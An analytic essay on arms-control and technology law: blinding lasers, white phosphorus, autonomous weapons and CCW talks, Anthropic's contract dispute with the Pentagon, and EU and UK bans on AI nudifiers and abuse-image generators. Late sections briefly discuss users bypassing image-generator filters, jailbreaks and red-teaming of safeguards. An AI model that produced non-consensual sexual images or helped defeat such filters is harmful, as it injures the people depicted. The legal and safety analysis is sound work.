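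The figure ignores the width of the visual field, so a soldier who lost most of his side vision but could still read the chart would not count as blind. A soldier who lost one eye would not count either, because the test uses both eyes together. The conference noted that a later meeting could reconsider the definition, including the field of vision. The 400-gram limit of 1868 was also a proxy, but an inspector could check it by weighing the projectile. An inspector cannot check the blindness threshold by measuring the laser alone, because the damage depends on the distance and where the beam strikes the retina as well as on the laser's power.

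### Aiming at binoculars

When an operator views the battlefield through a camera and a screen, a laser can burn out the camera's sensor without its beam reaching the operator's eyes. Binoculars and telescopic sights, however, pass light straight through to the eye. Binoculars that magnify seven times can send up to 49 times (7²) as much laser light into the pupil as would enter it without them.

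Article 3 mentions lasers "used against optical equipment", a phrase delegates added in the late talks on 3 October, apparently to win acceptance for Article 2. An army might claim it aimed at the binoculars and blinded their user incidentally. Doswald-Beck rejects this defence because the laser would leave the binoculars unharmed and certainly blind the person holding them. The injury is the only effect of the attack, so it can't be incidental. Peters agrees, and *Commentary on Protocol IV* also classes such lasers as anti-personnel weapons.

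That is convincing as a reading of Article 3, but Article 1 leaves another gap. Whether Article 1 applies depends on what the designers intended, and someone looking through binoculars does not have "unenhanced vision". A government could claim that it designed a laser to blind only people using magnifying optics, and Article 1 would not clearly cover it, even though the laser would also blind people without optics at shorter range. Doswald-Beck estimates that these weapons could blind people using optics at several kilometres and people without them at several hundred metres or more.

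A month after the conference, the European Parliament complained of loopholes for lasers that target optical systems. Doswald-Beck was more hopeful, because the United States had cancelled the LCMS even though it could have claimed the exemption for lasers used against optics. But this was a single cancellation by a government under pressure from its own legislators, so it is weak evidence of how other governments would behave.

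### Dazzlers and high-energy lasers

The ban on blinding lasers took effect on 30 July 1998, according to *Commentary on Protocol IV*. A dazzler shines a laser bright enough to obstruct someone's sight for a short time. *Laser Dazzler Effects and Applications*, a US military briefing, explains that the protocol does not prohibit dazzlers because they are designed to have temporary, harmless effects. It adds that each new device may need its own evaluation.

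The difficulty is that, as Doswald-Beck points out, any laser that blinds temporarily at one range will blind permanently at a closer one. Once a beam has spread out, its intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a dazzler that is just within the safe limit at 200 metres would be about four times too strong at 100 metres and 16 times too strong at 50. *Laser blinding weapons*, a page on a laser-safety website, describes one precaution, adding an eye-safe rangefinder. If a soldier ignores the rangefinder and fires from too close, the dazzler doesn't become a banned weapon, and the protection against such use comes from Article 2.

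Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs* (1998), published as the ban took effect, warned that lasers intended to attack eyes would undermine it. Even before the ban, it could be unclear whether a device counted as a blinding laser. In the early 1980s Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships. Doswald-Beck calls it the only blinding laser that anyone deployed, but the British government told Parliament that it had investigated "temporary dazzle effects". Human Rights Watch's later claim that nobody ever produced or used blinding lasers in armed conflict depends partly on how one classifies that device.

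The military lasers now spreading fastest are high-energy weapons that burn drones. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a US Army laser on the southern border has destroyed 11 aircraft. *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* (Altman, 2026) describes plans to protect the launch site with similar weapons. The Army also wants modular lasers that fit many kinds of vehicle (Trevithick, 2026, *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons It Can Put On "Any Vehicle"*). *Magic Bullet?* (Chapple) reports that some other militaries have also deployed anti-drone lasers.

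Article 1 bans these weapons only if blinding people is one of their intended functions. They may still endanger eyes, since even scattered reflections from the most powerful class of laser can be unsafe to look at. Here again the duty to take precautions matters more than the ban. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) examines a Chinese high-energy laser as a dual-use system and compares China's duties with those of Indonesia, which has no obligations under the protocol because it has not joined.

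### White phosphorus and "primarily designed"

The CCW's Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, shows how a test based on a weapon's main purpose can miss weapons that cause the same harm. It restricts weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, and excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental. White phosphorus catches fire when it meets oxygen, but armies also use it to make smoke screens and light up the battlefield. A government can therefore argue that its white phosphorus shells are for smoke and fall outside the protocol, even if they burn houses and people.

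*Uncontrolled Burn* (Docherty, 2026) documents 23 verified cases of Israeli forces using white phosphorus in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. Docherty argues that no specific treaty regulates these munitions. Human Rights Watch's *White Phosphorus* (2026) urged governments to take up the problem at the United Nations in October 2026.

Several countries asked the CCW's review conference in November 2026 for a year of dedicated talks on incendiary weapons. A few countries opposed the proposal, and the conference rejected it, according to Anadolu's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law* (2026). Docherty told the news agency that Israel's use of white phosphorus had broken international law. The general rules protecting civilians apply to white phosphorus however it is classified under Protocol III.

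The laser protocol's wording would only partly solve this. A rule on weapons designed to burn "as one of their combat functions" would cover a shell designed for both smoke and fire, but not one that was designed only for smoke and burned people just as badly. Natalie Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, recommends rules based on function and effect. A rule based on effects could cover both shells, but a similar rule for lasers might also have banned the rangefinders that governments insisted on keeping.

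### Why the ban held

Nunn attributes the success of Protocol IV to a line that was drawn early and was technically clear. The early timing did help, because in 1995 the US Army was still planning its tactics for the LCMS and no army had large stocks to give up. The line seems less clear than Nunn suggests, since the protocol does not describe the weapon in technical terms and delegates disagreed about its central word until the last week.

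Bruun offers another explanation, arguing that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons in which governments had no military interest. Blinding lasers are her example. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1995 that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and its operator may not be able to tell whether the beam has hit anyone. Human Rights Watch later conceded that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare".

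The claim that there was "no military interest" in blinding lasers is too strong, since by one estimate the United States had spent more than $400 million on tactical laser weapons by 1995. But American forces also had reason to fear them. The Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could make it dangerous for its troops to use binoculars or even look towards the enemy. Participants at an ICRC meeting in 1991 had predicted that rich countries would keep their lead in such weapons for at most 20 or 30 years. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they valued most.

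The sequence of events favours Bruun's explanation. Blinding lasers were just as new in 1988 and early 1995, when the United States opposed any ban, as in September 1995, when it changed its position. By then Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. The early timing made the LCMS easy to cancel, but Washington had still opposed a ban while the Army wanted the weapon.

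## Autonomous weapons and the human decision to attack

Governments gave up blinding lasers before any army relied on them. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies already use them and several large arms producers want to develop them further. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of tank. The sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape or weight. The user decides when to activate the weapon and which profile it uses, but does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

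### A function that many weapons can have

This definition does not require AI. A landmine meets it because the pressure plate is the sensor and the weight that sets it off is the profile. Guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship also meet it, as do some loitering munitions, which are small armed aircraft that circle over an area until they find something to attack. A missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a pilot does not meet the definition. Neither does software that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer approves every recommendation.

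Some of these weapons are autonomous only in one mode, and an army can add autonomy to a weapon it already owns. Bruun reports that Pakistan and Palestine therefore see autonomy as a capability and do not think a treaty has to begin by defining a class of weapons. India disagrees, arguing that states cannot know what they are regulating without a definition. Bruun sides with Pakistan because older treaties have banned functions, effects and uses as well as objects. She adds that autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, so governments may have to regulate how people make decisions, perhaps for the first time. Landmine law already comes close to doing this, because it permits a Claymore when a soldier fires it but bans it when a tripwire sets it off.

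The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), partly meets India's demand. It describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The word "identify", which is not in the ICRC's definition, might exclude simple mines, since a pressure plate doesn't identify anything.

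### The Red Cross's two tiers

The ICRC proposes to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others. It draws most of its limits from older rules:

| Proposed rule | Older rule that it resembles |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose working and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain | General ban on indiscriminate weapons |
| Ban weapons designed or used to target people | Mine Ban Treaty |
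| Limit the type of target | Cluster convention: submunitions must seek a single "target object" |
| Limit how long the weapon operates | 1907 rules on sea mines; timers and batteries in the 1996 mines protocol |
| Limit the number of strikes | Cluster convention: fewer than ten submunitions |
| Limit the area and keep civilians out of it | Fenced minefields; limits on incendiary attacks among civilians |
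| Require supervision and an off switch, or else self-destruction or self-neutralisation with a backup | Monitored minefields; timers and batteries again |

The ban on unpredictable weapons has the weakest precedent. A mine is indiscriminate but predictable, because it explodes when something heavy enough steps on it. The ICRC means systems whose machine-learning software keeps changing after activation, or whose output nobody can explain. It sets no threshold for "sufficiently", and a threshold would be hard to test. Trials of the M85 bomblet did not predict how often it would fail in Lebanon, and recognition software can encounter many more conditions that its testers left out.

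The ICRC gives several reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. A person's legal status can change in seconds, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected. A general profile of a human being cannot capture that change. Police forces might also adopt the weapons, and armed groups might acquire them. The ICRC's position is harder to defend for a fortified front line that no civilian has approached for months, where a machine that fired at any moving person would rarely hit a civilian. But the machine would also fire at a soldier crossing the line to surrender.

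The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only those objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a bus carrying troops because, unlike a tank, it may carry schoolchildren later the same day. The ICRC says that armies mostly use autonomous weapons this way already, usually where there are no civilians and with an operator who can intervene. The restrictions would therefore change little for armies today, but they would prevent armies from loosening these practices, as the ICRC reports some have begun to do.

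The ICRC's historical argument is less convincing. It presents the bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 as the great successes of banning a weapon before anyone fields it. But Russia already had exploding bullets in 1868, and armies later departed from the ban. The laser ban is a better precedent for early action, but it's a poor match for weapons that armies have already used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

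### What the experts kept and what they deleted

The CCW's expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a "set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. All 128 member states accepted the elements on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

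A July draft had already dropped two of the ICRC's main proposals, which were to ban targeting people and to limit attacks to military objectives by nature. The ICRC criticized both omissions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but still considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. The draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic and varied conditions.

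Further cuts followed in the last week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made other changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the result "monumental". He said the final elements still describe the weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them, and require human judgement and control.

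The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does.

| | ICRC proposal | Expert draft, July 2026 | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Banned | Use banned if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Realistic testing required |
| People as targets | Banned | No specific rule | Allowed after senior review |
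| Objects as targets | Only military objectives by nature | No specific limit | Some supervised defensive systems exempt from senior review |
| Human role | Supervision and ability to switch off | Judgement and control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |

The directive distinguishes between people and objects only to decide which weapons need extra approval. An operator-supervised gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles does not need the senior review, but a weapon designed to select soldiers as targets does, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. The directive does not forbid such a weapon outright.

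### Objections to a treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose legally binding rules, while some 100 states support them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members.

At the September meeting, Russia said that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive bans or restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war exists to prevent. Russia accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*,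 the United States also largely prefers to let individual states impose controls consistent with existing law.

Nobody disputes that existing law applies, but governments disagree about what it requires, for example which precautions are "feasible" for someone who cannot know where a weapon will strike. If each state decides for itself, one army may count a person watching a screen as "human control", while another counts a person who launched the weapon an hour earlier. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". Russia's point about reducing harm is stronger, since a munition that attacks only radars could well kill fewer civilians than an artillery barrage. But that justifies permitting the anti-radar weapon, as the ICRC would, and not one that targets people.

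Some other governments do not belong clearly to one camp. China spoke in favour of developing rules within the CCW and of a mandate acceptable to everyone. Because the CCW works by consensus, any opponent can veto such a mandate. Britain praised the experts' report and asked for a way forward with "broad support", but did not join a statement by some 50 states, including France and Germany, that called for a strict negotiating mandate. Pakistan told the November conference that it faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

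### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him about closed meetings.

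A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its key phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the screen showed a proposal for a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law. Delegates were unsure what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Supporters then weakened the proposal in several steps, from a protocol to an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements".

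At about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

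States now have until 2028 to try to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, who called this "pushing the can down the road". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, was more positive. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces its press release, which describes a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a "significant step forward".

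Løvold rightly objects that the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over any future binding rule, but they would have had the same veto under "negotiate, by consensus". The removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more. That phrase would have committed the drafters to prohibiting some weapons and restricting others, whereas an instrument without it could consist entirely of good practice.

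Campaigners want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans did. Such a treaty could include the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the experts left out, but it would probably begin without the United States, Russia or Israel.

### One munition and several target lists

The line between people and objects is harder to write into software than it looks. Suppose an army buys a loitering munition with a camera and a program that labels whatever is in view as a tank, a truck, a person and so on. A short settings file lists which of these the munition may attack.

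The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase close to the Mine Ban Treaty's. It adds weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person, and it applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way. Including "used" avoids part of the old argument over sensitive fuzes, because an army could not excuse itself by citing the manufacturer's intentions.

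| Setting | Ban on targeting people | Limit to military objectives by nature |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tanks | Permitted | Permitted |
| Attack tanks, but abort if people are nearby | Permitted | Permitted |
| Attack any truck | Permitted, although the driver may die | Forbidden |
| Attack a motorcycle only if someone is riding it | Unclear | Forbidden, unless the profile is specifically military |
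| Attack tanks and people | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The munition that aborts when people are nearby has to recognise people, as does the one that attacks them. A rule against recognising people would therefore remove a useful precaution. The program and its weights are the same in every row of the table, so an operator could turn a lawful weapon into a banned one by adding a word to the settings file.

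Mistakes also blur the line. The munition, set to attack only tanks, might fly over five tanks and 1,000 people. If it recognises a tank 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a person for a tank once in 1,000 times, there would be on average 4.5 correct matches and one false one. If it meets them in random order and dives on the first match, the chance that it attacks a person is 1 ÷ 5.5, or about 18 per cent. Software with a tenth of the false matches would cut this to about 2 per cent. Sending the original munition over an area with the same five tanks but only ten people would cut it to about 0.2 per cent.

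These figures are invented, and real errors are concentrated in bad light or unfamiliar terrain, but the figures suggest why the ICRC wants limits on area and duration as well as on target type. A longer search over a busier area gives the software more people to mistake for targets. It is also unclear whether a munition that often mistakes people for vehicles is "designed or used" to be triggered by people. Britain and the ICRC disagreed over the same question about tilt rods.

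The CCW has no inspectors. If a future treaty did, the airframe, camera and explosive would look the same to them whatever the munition's settings. A warhead that scatters fragments would suggest that the munition was meant for use against people, and one that pierces armour would suggest that it was not, though either can kill a person. Inspectors could measure how long the battery lasts, test the self-destruct device and check that the operator's abort button works. The settings file would be far less informative, because even if the army opened it for them, a technician could replace it after they left, perhaps by radio with the munition already in flight.

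After an attack, investigators could tell whether the munition had selected a person if it had transmitted its video and the label that triggered the dive, and if the army kept the data and handed it over. Before an attack, the main check is a state's own legal review. The ICRC says that an army must repeat the review whenever a software change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets, which may mean reviewing every update.

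### A line drawn by contract

In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to impose a similar limit on the Pentagon. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for all lawful purposes.

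Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not have been enough.

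The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, and that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. That objection is partly reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But the Pentagon was also asking Anthropic to delete a ban on things the Pentagon said it did not intend to do. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

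Anthropic's limit was a use rule, because its model could do both the forbidden and the permitted work. Like the ICRC's definition, the limit did not rule out hasty human approval. If Claude proposes a hundred targets and an officer approves each after a few seconds, a human has made the decision and the weapon is not fully autonomous. The limit also bound only one supplier. Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. According to the wording OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the Pentagon writes that policy and can change it.

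## AI systems that generate sexual images without consent

In 2026 the European Union and Britain passed laws that can make an image generator itself illegal, whereas Anthropic's terms limited what one customer could do with a model that stayed legal for everyone. An image generator is an AI system that makes pictures from a written description or alters a photograph the user supplies. The laws cover generators of child sexual abuse material and "nudifiers", which make fake sexual images of real people without their consent.

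### Nearly the same weights

People who want a model for making abuse images rarely build one from scratch. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes offenders who take ordinary models, train them further for this purpose and sell the resulting models. The lawful model and the abusive one may therefore share almost all their weights. An inspector comparing the two files would find no distinct component that separates them, as a tripwire can separate a banned mine from a permitted one.

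A law cannot simply ban the ability to depict a naked body, because artists and medical teachers use it. Whether an image of an adult is legal often depends on consent, which the picture does not show, so one of two identical images can be lawful and the other unlawful. Images of child sexual abuse are easier to classify because nobody's consent can make them legal.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025. The factsheet reports this as a rise of 26,385 per cent, which implies only 13 the year before. The charity also found a web page with links to AI models optimised to depict 128 named victims. British law already made it a crime to create or possess the images, but not to possess the models.

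The European ban followed a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of the social network X. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls on X after Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025. Because Grok is a general-purpose tool, a law against only purpose-built nudifiers would probably not have covered it.

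### The European ban

Article 5 of the AI Act of 2024, the European Union's main law on AI, bans certain practices outright, including some uses of biometric identification. It did not originally ban nudifiers. According to Euronews (2026), the EU had treated their output as a matter of privacy and online content. The article quotes Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, on the resulting "big lack of legal certainty." The European Commission left nudifiers out of the amendments it proposed in November 2025. The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Parliament approved the final package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*.

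The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. The law distinguishes providers, who put a system on the market, from deployers, who use one, and there are three ways to break it:

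1. A provider offers a system whose "intended purpose" is to make such material.
2. A provider offers a system for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and which lacks adequate safeguards.
3. A deployer uses a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material".

The safeguards in the second case must be "reasonable and adequate" and must "reliably prevent" the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The provider must also correct any misuse that it observes or others report. The regulation's preamble lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the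 likelihood of such material.

The ban on non-consensual material does not cover images of cartoonish bodies, images of unidentifiable people, or edits that expose no more of the body than the original picture, such as a changed background. A company may also sell a system that generates intimate images of adults if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

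The rule for deployers covers someone who bypasses a lawful system's filters, but not someone who receives a prohibited image by accident or who uses a poorly protected system for something innocent. It also has a large gap, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home falls under national criminal law instead.

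Providers may still develop a system that can make such images, because the ban starts when they put it on the market or into service. The laser protocol similarly forbids governments to use or transfer blinding lasers but not to build them.

### Two British offences

Two sections of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* create criminal offences with different legal tests, one for fake intimate images and one for child sexual abuse images.

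| | Section 99 | Section 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Fake intimate images of a person | Child sexual abuse images |
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | The same, and possessing |
| How a court classifies the tool | By what a reasonable person would consider it to be for | By whether someone "made or adapted" it for such images |
| Defence based on safeguards | "All reasonable steps" | None |
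| Maximum prison term | 3 years | 5 years |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not in force in late July 2026, with no date set |

Both sections apply to a "thing", which includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". That covers a file of weights on a laptop as well as a website. The European ban applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models, so it is less clear that uploading weights alone would violate the ban.

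Under section 99, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the defendant made or supplied the thing as a generator of fake intimate images. The definition of a generator does not mention consent, which is relevant only to the defence. A company that sells such a tool to consenting adults must therefore prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent other uses.

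Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has no defence for a developer who took precautions. It protects people who received a generator unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and people who possessed or supplied one without knowing or having cause to suspect what it was. It also provides defences for police work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Internet companies that only carry or store other people's files are exempt unless they learn what the files are and then fail to remove them.

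The British phrase "made or adapted" covers more than the laser protocol's "specifically designed", because it includes a person who alters someone else's lawful product. Canada's landmine statute does the same with the word "altered". But neither British section deals expressly with a generator that has several purposes, whereas delegates in Vienna specified that a laser is banned if blinding is even one of its combat functions.

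Section 99 settles whose view of the purpose counts, which the laser protocol left open. When governments argued over anti-vehicle mines that a pedestrian can set off, Britain maintained that the designer's purpose was decisive. Under its own law on image generators, purpose is now judged from external circumstances, which presumably include how the seller advertises the tool and what customers are known to do with it. Section 72 has no such provision, so the courts will have to decide how to establish what a model was made for.

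### When missing safeguards make a product illegal

The laser protocol has no equivalent of the European rule on safeguards. Under the protocol, a tank's rangefinder stays lawful even if its user takes no precautions against blinding people. If the European rule applied to lasers, a rangefinder that would foreseeably blind people would itself be illegal unless it had a reliable safeguard, such as a mechanism that cuts off the beam.

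The safeguards requirement makes it harder for a seller to escape a ban by changing its sales material, as the makers of the Chinese ZM-87 laser could have done. The AI Act defines intended purpose largely by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that renamed its nudifier a fashion app could therefore better argue that sexual images were not the intended purpose. But if the app still undressed people on request, the company would also need adequate safeguards. The law firm Paul, Weiss likewise reads the ban as covering both purpose-built nudifiers and general-purpose generators without reasonable safeguards.

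A product can also change from legal to banned without any change to its weights. Suppose a company launches a well-filtered generator, and a month later users start sharing a way around the filter. If the company knows and does nothing, it is no longer correcting reported misuse, and its system may become prohibited. If the company repairs the filter, the system is lawful again. Because adequacy depends on the state of the art, a filter could also become inadequate because other companies' filters have improved.

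### One model in three versions

Suppose a developer trains a general image model and offers it on its own website with strong filters. A second company licenses the same weights and offers them with weak filters, so ordinary users can repeatedly produce fake nudes of real people and abuse images of children. A third person trains a copy further, specifically to make both kinds of image, and sells it.

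| Version | EU Article 5 | UK section 99 | UK section 72, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, strong filters | Legal to offer | Probably legal | Legal |
| Same model, weak filters | Banned | Depends on what a reasonable person would think it was for | Probably legal |
| Fine-tuned for abuse | Banned | Crime to make, adapt or supply | Crime to make, adapt, supply or possess |

The laws agree about the first and last versions. A test of purpose alone would separate those two, if someone could prove the purpose.

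The two laws treat the model with weak filters differently. The second company meant to sell a tool for editing holiday photographs, which is irrelevant under the European law but matters a great deal under section 99. If a jury accepts that a reasonable person would see the tool as a photo editor, there is no offence, and the company does not need to defend its filters. If the company hinted at nude images in its advertising, or kept a popular undressing function after complaints, the jury might decide otherwise, and the defence of reasonable steps would then fail because the filters were weak.

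Section 72 probably does not apply to the second company, even if its customers make images of children. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. The Act does not explicitly exempt developers, but the words "made or adapted for use" support the government's reading.

Fines under the EU ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit is the higher of these figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. Oddly, a general-purpose AI company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for weak filters, while a purpose-built nudifier business with a turnover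 of €2 million would face at most €140,000. For the person who fine-tuned the model for abuse, a British prison sentence is a greater threat than the fine.

### How good a filter has to be

The European rule does not specify an acceptable failure rate. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding, also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This difference matters when a system is heavily used. If users make a million attempts and a filter stops 99.9 per cent of them, 1,000 prohibited images get through, and a filter ten times better would still let through 100.

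Companies also have to comply before the guidance is final. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Cautious companies may block far more than the law requires, including lawful art and medical images. According to the preamble, however, the restriction on expression is proportionate because the rule on intimate material covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented.

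Judging by the M85 bomblet's record, a fixed number would probably not have removed the uncertainty. A filter is even harder to test than a fuze because some users try to defeat it, and a test covers only the attempts that the testers thought of. The duty to correct misuse is easier to enforce, since an authority can find out when a company received a complaint and what it did next. The vagueness is therefore tolerable for hosted systems, whose providers can act on complaints.

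### Models that anyone can download

Open models are the harder case, because their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Before legislators settled the text, the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) warned that a ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked legislators not to hold providers who had taken appropriate precautions liable for jailbreaks (ways of tricking a system past its safeguards). Its *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argues that liability should fall on third parties who deliberately remove the safeguards.

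The final text partly accommodates them. A provider is responsible for what its system does "without requiring significant technical modification", so it should not have to answer for someone who retrains the model. The preamble adds that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. But the regulation does not define "significant". If removing a safeguard from a downloaded model takes a few minutes and no expertise, an authority could reasonably call the modification insignificant, and the developer might have no lawful way to release that model. The leniency about corrections is also awkward, because it places the lightest duty on developers whose mistakes are hardest to reverse.

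Other critics think the ban covers too little. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want it to include the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which send visitors to nudifiers. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That count includes search results for pages that may never have held an image. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. But 22 members appeared on gateway pages that placed a link to a nudifier beside their biography or portrait. Someone could use such a page to make an image within minutes, and the site's owner does not have to provide an AI system.

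The Commission has started with the companies that lead users to nudifiers. On 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of these apps, using its powers under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The ban also binds foreign developers who serve European users, but it is easier to remove a small offshore operator's app from an app store than to fine the operator.

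European countries were also not ready to enforce the ban while it was being prepared. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported that only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market, and that even these authorities had limited powers until national parliaments passed laws. Luxembourg's regulators could act under data protection law but not yet under the AI Act.

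### Testing that could itself be a crime

A provider has to show that its safeguards work, and the obvious way is to try to defeat them, which developers call red-teaming. Testers can do this for images of adults by using photographs of consenting volunteers. When they test safeguards against child sexual abuse material, however, a successful attack would produce an illegal image, so the tester might commit an offence by finding a fault that the law requires the company to fix.

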